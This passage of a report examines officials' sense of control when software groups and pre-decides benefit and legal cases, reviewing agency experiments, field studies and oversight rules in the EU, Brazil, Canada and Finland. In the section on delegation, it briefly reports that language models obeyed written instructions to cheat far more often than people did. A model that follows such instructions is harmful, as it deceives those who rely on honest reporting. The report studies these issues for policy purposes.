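These results warrant some caution. Automation had no clear effect at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, although binding is usually strongest when the delay is short. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the best delay depends on the task, but they proposed this after seeing the results. Participants who had just worked out a heading may also have paid less attention to time, which can make an interval seem shorter. Each person's time estimates had an average correlation of −0.84 with their ratings, but only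 across four levels, and any two measures that change steadily from one level to the next will correlate strongly.

### The dispute over what binding measures

Binding might reflect only a belief that one event caused another, which would make it a poor measure of felt control. Suzuki and colleagues tested this in virtual reality in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button move on its own. Binding was just as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button themselves.

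Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this. In their first experiment, with 26 people, the true delays averaged 467 milliseconds. Participants estimated 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button and 335 when they watched the hand. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that the earlier study had hidden this difference by mixing short and long delays, because people who are unsure of a duration shift their estimates towards the average. But the difference remained when they mixed the delays too. Their results support the role of intention but don't explain why the earlier study found no difference.

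Other evidence favours the sceptics. The 2022 review *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that intention has at most a small effect on binding. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), people showed similar binding with human and computer partners, but binding matched their reported sense of agency only in the human pairs. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) reports no correlation between binding and scores on a questionnaire about the sense of agency. A researcher who measured only binding in Marsh's office could therefore get a clear result and be unable to interpret it.

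#### Giving a computer an instruction

Much automated casework consists of choosing an option and letting the system carry it out. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied this with a game. A participant pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved in that direction to win or lose points. In some rounds the participant chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar for a random one.

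In data from 47 people, the researchers found binding between the keypress and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction did not affect binding in either case, but it greatly affected what people said afterwards. Those who had chosen the direction mostly judged that they had caused the ghost to move, whereas those who had pressed the space bar mostly judged that they had not.

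Didion and colleagues' results show weaker binding for the ghost's movement than for the voice, but they do not prove that binding was absent for the movement. The researchers first adjusted the timing errors for the length of each interval. Errors adjusted in the usual way average zero across all the data, so if they are negative for one interval, they will tend to be positive for the other.

The judgments are easier to apply to casework. An official who clicks "next" to process a batch gives no specific instruction, and may feel less responsible for a refusal than one who selects "refuse: can do seated work" from a list, even if both had the same power to stop it.

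#### Who made the choice

All these experiments concern actions and their effects, but an official's main task is to reach a decision. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) argues that researchers have rarely measured agency over decisions, the experience of forming and committing to one's own choice. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) illustrates the gap with a magician who steers a spectator towards a particular card. The spectator feels free, takes the card and may show normal binding, even though the magician determined the choice.

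A suggested finding could steer an official in the same way. Marsh might sincerely say she decided Dorn's claim, even though she would have decided it differently without the suggestion.

### Delegation and dishonesty

If people feel less responsible for what a machine does on their behalf, they may also behave worse. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in Nature in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the main task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

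People's honesty depended on how they instructed the machine. About 95% were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, and about 75% when they had to write explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a three. When they just set a vague goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, 12 to 16% were honest, because they could benefit from a lie without having to spell it out.

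The team also asked people and language models to carry out written instructions. The models were far more likely than people to obey an instruction to cheat outright. Explicit prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually did not eliminate it.

These results do not transfer easily to officials. The participants made money by cheating, whereas Marsh gains nothing from a wrongful refusal, except perhaps time towards a target. She also receives the machine's output rather than instructing it. The participants are more like a manager who tells a system to clear a backlog without specifying how many claimants it may wrongly refuse. But the experiments measured dishonesty, not felt control. A weaker sense of responsibility is a plausible explanation for the cheating, but being able to cheat without explicitly asking the machine to do so might be enough to explain it.

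### Officials who ignore or work around a system

Staff at Marsh's agency may not obey the software. Since 2020, Pennsylvania's criminal courts have had a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will be convicted again within three years. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and staff of the commission that built the tool. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and described it with words such as "useless" and "boring". The commission's data also showed that the tool had no effect on sentences.

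Pruss found that even judges who supported risk assessment in general had no use for this tool, for reasons more mundane than defending their independence. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the tool's most controversial features. Judges no longer saw a score, only a box suggesting that they seek additional information if the defendant's risk was low or high. This usually meant ordering a report on the defendant, and counties already had their own practices for when to do that. The commission had also informed judges poorly about the tool.

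Only 17% of the judges whom Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and she thinks those who did probably knew more about such tools than most judges. That makes their indifference more striking. But a judge can ignore a text box without penalty, whereas Marsh falls behind her colleagues each time she takes a claim out of its group. The study shows that advice alone does not remove an official's power, but it cannot show what happens when disagreeing takes time that managers count.

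In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers who screen calls about possible neglect see a risk score for each family. In a 2022 study of four years of decisions, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated that following the score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. The screeners reduced the gap to 9 points by considering each family's wider situation and allowing for factors the algorithm could not take into account.

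Devansh Saxena and colleagues spent eight months observing a child welfare agency in the American Midwest for an ethnography published in 2021. The agency used a questionnaire about each child's needs to help set the payments to foster parents. Caseworkers learned which answers raised the score, and some adjusted them to secure more money for a family. Those caseworkers kept some power over the outcome, but only by entering answers they did not believe. This resembles Seeman's normlessness, in which people expect to reach a proper goal only by improper means. The policy alienation scale has no questions about normlessness.

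Resistance can also harm people. Pruss cites research finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation of leniency if the defendant was Black. An agency can tell that officials still have power by counting how often they override a system, but it would have to read the cases to judge whether they used that power well.

### Recording what officials change

In addition to its satisfaction survey, the Colorado trial recorded what officials, called adjudicators, did with the AI tool's suggestions. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them questions. The tool suggested topics, the adjudicator picked some or added others, and the tool drafted the questions. The adjudicator could then edit, delete or add questions.

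Magesh and colleagues gave each of 200 old claims to four of the eight adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator used the tool every other week, so the researchers could compare the same person's work with and without it. This produced 788 drafts. Quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

The researchers measured editing by counting the short, three-part sequences of text that each AI draft shared with the final version. Adjudicators used 22% of the AI drafts unchanged, replaced 1% almost entirely, and changed part of the text in the rest. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions to the AI's originals, so the changes were improvements and not just matters of taste.

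Comparing the tool's drafts with the adjudicators' edited versions gives better evidence of actual control than a questionnaire, because it records behaviour. Magesh and colleagues found no sign that adjudicators relied on the tool too much, which is a reasonable conclusion for the trial but goes a little beyond what the measure can prove. Nobody planted errors in the drafts, so an adjudicator who left one unchanged may have checked it and found it good, or may not have checked it. Text similarity is also a poor guide to how much an edit matters. Changing "Did you tell your manager?" to "Did you tell your manager that you were ill?" could decide a claim but would barely alter a long draft, and an adjudicator could reword every sentence without changing the substance.

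The adjudicators also worked without a queue of real claimants waiting. Editing took time, and the tool saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Draft quality did not improve overall. A manager who had bought the tool to save time would have reason to discourage editing, and the share of unchanged drafts might then rise well above 22%.

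The trial found better drafts among adjudicators who said the tool often helped them think of new topics, but only two adjudicators said this. The researchers suggest that the tool could reduce differences between adjudicators, which is worth testing on a larger group.

### The study nobody has done

No published study appears to have measured officials' alienation before and after an agency began clustering its cases. The Appeals Council trial measured speed and returned work, and the Colorado trial did not group cases. Any claim about whether clustering alienates officials is therefore an inference from other kinds of research.

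An agency could run the missing study without much difficulty by introducing grouping at different times for randomly chosen officials and surveying everyone at each stage. It would have to reword the policy alienation scale so that officials could answer it both before and after they had a grouping program, for example with a statement about "the way cases reach me". The agency could record edits and opened documents at the same time, to find out whether officials who felt powerless had also stopped changing outcomes.

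The number of officials needed depends on how large an effect matters. For a simple comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb is

n ≈ 16s² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group, s is the standard deviation of the scores and d is the difference to be detected. Scores for operational powerlessness in Tummers's survey had a standard deviation of 0.77. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 38 officials in each group, and detecting a fifth of a point would take about 237. Surveying the same people before and after would usually reduce both numbers. A large benefits agency has enough staff for either version, but a trial like Colorado's, with eight adjudicators, could miss even a substantial rise in alienation.

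## Safeguards and the evidence for them

An agency can protect its officials' control over cases without waiting for a study of alienation, but the right safeguard depends on what the officials lack. Colleen Taylor understood why Robodebt's debts were wrong but had no power to stop them. The Canadian officer who refused Kimia Khosravi's application had full authority to decide it but apparently misunderstood it. In Indiana, workers completed tasks from a queue, and nobody was responsible for a family's whole case.

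A measure that restores one of power, knowledge or responsibility may not restore the other two. For example, an override button would not have helped Khosravi, because her officer already had the power to grant the permit.

### Power to change the outcome

#### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many that authorities use to decide on benefits, visas and asylum. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation".

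This is clear enough for a single claim. For a batch, it most naturally means that Marsh must be able to remove Dorn without rejecting the whole batch. But the article does not require her to look at each claim before confirming it, or limit how many refusals she may confirm with one click. It requires two people to verify a result only for biometric identification, such as face recognition. A regulator could still demand stricter oversight of batches, because the article requires oversight to suit a system's risks and context.

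A clustering program might not count as high-risk. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. The Appeals Council's tool, which suggested a reading order, looks preparatory, but it also sorted claimants by age and impairment, which might amount to profiling.

Article 14 does not yet bind benefit agencies. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date for benefit, visa and court systems to 2 December 2027. The rules apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that installs a grouping program in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore run it for more than two and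 a half years before Article 14 applies.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older European rule that already applies, generally prohibits decisions with legal or similarly serious effects if they rest solely on automated processing, although a law can authorise them. A human signature does not necessarily take a decision outside the rule. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) explains that under official guidelines the person involved must have the authority and competence to influence the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Marsh has the authority, but if she confirms 41 refusals in a minute, she cannot have considered all the relevant data, so Dorn would have a good argument that the software made the decision.

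He would have a weaker argument against software that only sorts cases. From 2015 to 2020, the British Home Office used a program that rated visa applicants' risk, partly by nationality, and officials examined some applicants more closely as a result. When campaigners challenged it, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It agreed to stop using the program before a court could rule on that defence. The EU's Court of Justice has since held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when it plays a "determining role" in a bank's refusal. Palmiotto expects this test to be harder to apply in other fields, because the bank in that case had clearly exercised no discretion.

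#### Brazil

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615* (2025) gives Brazilian judges stronger guarantees. The council, which oversees court administration, banned systems whose results people cannot review or change. Judges must be able to examine the data and method behind a result, and no system may restrict or replace their final authority. Ferrari, who served on the council's working group on generative AI, and colleagues compare the resolution's risk categories with those in the EU's AI Act.

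The resolution has no separate rule for batches, and the most dangerous step in batch work can fall outside its high-risk category. Software that groups cases is low-risk if a person supervises it. The low-risk category also includes software that detects relevant precedents, drafts text on a judge's instructions or only prepares for a high-risk task. Software is high-risk if it reaches conclusions about how a law or precedent applies to particular facts. A court that uses high-risk software must assess its impact, audit it regularly and keep automatic logs where technically possible.

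If the Minas Gerais court repeated its 2018 session today, every program involved could be low-risk. Someone would still have to decide whether a ruling on unlawful contracts applies to Bruno's emergency contract. Software that made this decision would be high-risk and subject to stricter rules, but those rules would not apply if a judge made it by accepting a list of search results without reading them.

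#### A route out of the group

Marsh can already take Dorn out of his group, but doing so takes time that her manager counts. This option would be workable if she could remove a claim with one click and a short reason, and got credit for the extra work. Brazilian law lets the parties themselves argue that their case differs from the precedent. Marsh's agency could give Dorn a similar chance by telling him in the refusal letter that it decided his claim as part of a group, and on what assumption. He would then know to mention that he cannot sit for more than twenty minutes.

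None of the agencies discussed so far has published figures on how often officials remove cases from a group. The Appeals Council made its tool voluntary, but its reported results do not show how many people declined to use it. An agency could test whether officials use their power to remove cases by placing a few claims in the wrong groups, blocking any wrong decisions before they are issued, and counting how many claims the officials remove. It could then repeat the test after it began crediting officials for the extra time that removing a case takes. If removals rose, the lack of credit had probably discouraged officials from using the power.

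### Knowledge of the individual case

#### Automation bias

An official who can reverse a result still has to notice that it is wrong, and automation bias makes this less likely. Psychologists documented this bias in cockpits and elsewhere well before modern AI. Someone may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow a recommendation despite evidence against it. Marsh would make the first mistake if she never looked for a psychiatric condition, and the second if she read the sister's letter and confirmed the refusal anyway.

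Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the output too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) believe this is the first time EU law has explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, but they doubt that the rule will achieve much. The duty falls on the company that provides the software, but the bias occurs in the agency that uses it, where managers control the workload and the training. However, the Act separately requires the agency to appoint competent overseers.

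The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that Marsh relied on the system too much, someone would have to know what she would have decided without it, and many legal decisions have no agreed right answer to compare with. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and users should be responsible for applying it. The EU has also relaxed its general rule on training. Agencies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the EU now asks them only to take measures that support this understanding.

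The bias is not inevitable. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. The last experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. This finding counts against the idea that officials defer to computers in particular. But it does not show that officials check advice well, because they may also trust a colleague's summary too much.

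A warning about automation bias is therefore a modest safeguard. It might make Marsh more careful for a week, but it would not show her which of the 41 refusals is wrong or give her time to find out.

#### Access to the full file

With Chinook, Radar and the British interview summaries, officials can still open the original documents. This access is necessary, and Brazil's resolution requires something similar, but having access does not mean that anyone uses it. A better display would link each statement in a summary to its source and list the documents the summary leaves out. If Marsh's screen showed "letter from claimant's sister, p. 212, not summarised", she would at least have a reason to open the letter.

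It is still an open question whether page references help officials catch errors as well as save time. The Home Office could have tested this by giving references to only some of the officials in its pilots.

#### Limits on pace

Simple arithmetic can show that nobody could have read the files. If an official approves 280 cases in an hour, each case gets

3,600 seconds / 280 = about 13 seconds

That may be enough time to read a name and a diagnosis and click a button, but it is not enough to check whether a precedent fits. If the check took two minutes per case, 280 cases would take nine hours and twenty minutes, a little over one working day. This would be a small addition for a court that spent weeks preparing a batch.

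An agency could limit approvals per hour, or make the system hold a batch until someone has opened a minimum set of documents in each file. Officials can satisfy either rule without thinking, by leaving a file open and waiting. A limit also delays easy cases, which hurts people who are ill or short of money. It makes most sense for unfavourable decisions that depend on individual facts, as Dorn's does.

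Indirect evidence supports giving officials more time. In the Indian loan experiment, slower officers were less swayed by the previous case, but they chose their own pace and may have been more careful to begin with. The experiment's results on pay are stronger evidence, because the researchers set the pay themselves. Rewarding accuracy might therefore work better than limiting how fast officials decide cases, although the loan officers had no backlog to clear.

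### Responsibility for the result

#### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame when the system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense. The operator may have had little control over what happened.

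One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but because of misleading instruments, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

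Marsh is in a similar position. Her screen leaves out the fact that would have changed her mind, and her name is on the letter. If a newspaper reported the refusal of Dorn's claim, readers would probably ask why Marsh had not read page 212, and would be less likely to ask who designed the summary or set the number of claims she must finish each day.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a concept, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame. Sometimes others do, as when the Robodebt royal commission directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials rather than compliance officers like Taylor. Readers in the Chinese experiment also blamed a reviewer less when the reviewer had less control, but they knew from the stories how much control the reviewer had. People who hear about a real mistake often don't know this, and an agency may prefer not to tell them.

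#### Green's case against oversight rules

The American researcher Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that laws can create this problem. He examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws in them:

- People are generally unable to do what the policies expect. They often follow bad advice, and sometimes reject good advice.
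- The promise of oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a program that it would otherwise have to reject, on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes.

When the official fails to catch the program's errors, attention turns to the official instead of the vendor and the managers who chose the program. For Marsh, a rule that "a human makes the final decision" could be worse than useless, because it would let her agency keep a poor grouping program and make her answer for the results.

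Green proposes two-stage institutional oversight rather than removing the official. The agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and show with evidence that the human oversight it plans will work. The public or its representatives then review this justification, and the agency may adopt the tool only if they approve.

#### Replies to Green

People sometimes oversee algorithms well. The call screeners in Allegheny County and the adjudicators in Colorado both improved on what the software gave them. But the screeners knew things the score left out, and the adjudicators had no queue of real claimants waiting. Marsh has neither advantage when she works from the summary. These cases refute the claim that people can never oversee an algorithm, but they fit well with Green's demand that an agency prove its own arrangement works.

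Another reply is that officials might check less carefully if they stopped being responsible. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Those who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of automation bias than the others. Holding Marsh answerable for how carefully she checks might therefore help, if she has the time and documents to do so. The unfairness Elish describes arises when Marsh has to answer for things she could not control.

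Institutional review also has weaknesses. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that Robodebt's method was unlawful, but the scheme went ahead. Reviewers need the power to block a system, which Green's second stage would give them. But if they approve a system before anyone uses it, they can only judge the plan. An agency might promise ten minutes for each file, then allow less once the backlog grows. Reviewers would need to return after a year and check the actual pace.

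The British Home Office tested its summaries in asylum pilots before adopting them, which is more than many agencies do, but officials saw only summaries that specialists had already checked. A reviewer applying Green's standard would have asked for another trial that included the faulty summaries, with a second check before any decision went out.

#### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since 2020, includes part of what Green wants. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using such a system. Das and colleagues describe this as a questionnaire with mostly yes-or-no or scaled answers, covering for example whether the system affects access to services and whether a person can intervene. The answers produce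 a score and an impact level from I to IV. At levels I and II, the system may decide without a person's direct involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for outside review and explanations.

The directive sets one level for the whole system, so it treats the four-hundredth refusal of the day like the first. It does not limit how many final decisions one person may make in an hour. The department also answers the questionnaire itself, and Das and colleagues cite research suggesting that closed questions leave out much of how a system works in practice. IRCC published its assessment of the visa triage model, along with a review by the National Research Council. But it maintains that Chinook, a spreadsheet that displays files and suggests reasons for refusing them, contains no decision-making algorithm, so Chinook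 can be used without an assessment.

#### Finland's 2023 rules

Finland's constitution makes officials personally responsible for their official acts. In 2019 the parliamentary ombudsman's office criticised the tax authority for automated decisions for which no identifiable official was responsible. Rules in force since May 2023 allow an authority to decide a matter automatically only if it needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. People must write the processing rules in advance, based on the law, which in effect excludes models that learn their criteria from past cases.

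The authority must also formally decide to use the system, document how it works, monitor its quality and specify who is responsible for it. If the system goes wrong, responsibility therefore lies with the people who approved its rules, not with the employee on duty. In most cases, a person who receives an unfavourable automated decision can ask an official to review it free of charge.

Of the four sets of rules, Finland's addresses batches most fully, because it limits which cases can go into one. The agency could not refuse Dorn automatically, because whether he can sit through a working day needs individual consideration. But the limit applies only when no official decides. If Marsh confirms each refusal, the decisions are no longer automatic, and these rules set no standard for how closely she must look at each case.

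| Rules | What they require in a single case | What they add for a batch |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | The overseer can disregard or reverse the result | Nothing specific, though oversight must suit the risk |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | The judge can review and change the result, and remains responsible for it | Nothing specific, and grouping alone is low-risk |
| Canada, directive | At levels III and IV, a person makes the final decision | Nothing specific |
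| Finland, 2023 rules | No automatic decision if the case needs individual consideration | Every case in the batch must pass this test |

### Checking decisions afterwards

#### Working records

If Dorn appeals, the reviewer needs to know what Marsh saw. The agency could keep the summary as it appeared on her screen, the group he was in, the suggested finding, her changes and a log of the documents she opened. Canada deletes most of the equivalent material every day. Brazil's resolution requires court systems to label AI-generated products in their usage logs. According to the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, judges who use generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must record it automatically. The record is for statistics, monitoring and audits, so a party may never learn of it.

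Logs would protect Marsh too. They could show that the summary omitted the letter, and that she had four minutes for the claim because of a target she didn't set. But logging every document she opens is also surveillance. If managers used the logs to rank employees, she might open files just to be seen opening them, and she might well feel less trusted and less in control. An agency can reduce this risk by reserving the logs for appeals and audits and barring managers from using them in performance ratings. No agency discussed so far has reported whether keeping such records improved its decisions.

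#### Feedback to every handler

When a reviewer corrects a decision, the system could notify everyone who worked on the case. In the example based on the VA's queue, both Marsh and the colleague in Ohio who forgot Dorn's psychiatric records would learn of the correction. The VA planned a narrower change, and its managers gave Congress no figures comparing error rates with and without such feedback.

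Social Security gives its hearing judges an online tool that shows how the Appeals Council treated their decisions and why, with links to training on the problems it found. The agency introduced the tool alongside many other reforms, so it is hard to tell whether the tool itself has improved the judges' work. The agency could easily run a trial by notifying a random half of its staff about corrections to their decisions for six months, then comparing the two halves' later errors.

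If Marsh got feedback only from appeals, she would hear about wrongful refusals that claimants challenged, but almost never about those where the claimant gave up, or about payments she should have refused. Feedback therefore works best when it also draws on a random sample of finished cases.

#### Random audits

Suppose an agency has made 500 grouped decisions and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer picks 50 at random and reads the complete files. The chance that the sample misses all 10 errors is

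(450/500) × (449/499) × ... × (441/491) ≈ 0.35

Each of the ten fractions is the chance that one more wrong decision falls among the 450 unread files, given that all the earlier ones did. The audit therefore finds at least one error about 65% of the time. The reviewer would have to read about 130 files to raise this to 95%.

| Wrong decisions among the 500 | Chance that a check of 50 finds at least one |
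|---|---|
| 2 | 19% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 28 | 95% |

An audit that finds no errors does not prove that there are none. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 50 of the 500 files, the agency can be fairly confident that fewer than 28 of the decisions are wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer notices only 80% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 57%. A reviewer who starts from the same summary as Marsh will tend to miss the same things, so the reviewer should start with the full file and see her decision only after reaching a view. The audit should also include approvals, or officials will learn that only refusals can get them into trouble.

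An audit's ability to reveal a problem depends more on the size of its sample than on the share of cases it covers. The Home Office checked only a tiny share of its interview summaries after the pilot, but that sample was enough to show a serious problem, if the department picked it at random. The larger weakness is that an audit corrects only the cases it includes. When about a fifth of the sample fails, a similar share of the unchecked summaries has probably failed, and officials are already using those summaries.

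One advantage of grouped decisions is that finding one mistake helps the reviewer find others, because cases decided by the same reasoning tend to contain the same mistakes. If the audit shows that Marsh's agency overlooked Dorn's depression, the other 40 files in Dorn's group may contain the same error, and the agency can reread them all before it sends out another batch.
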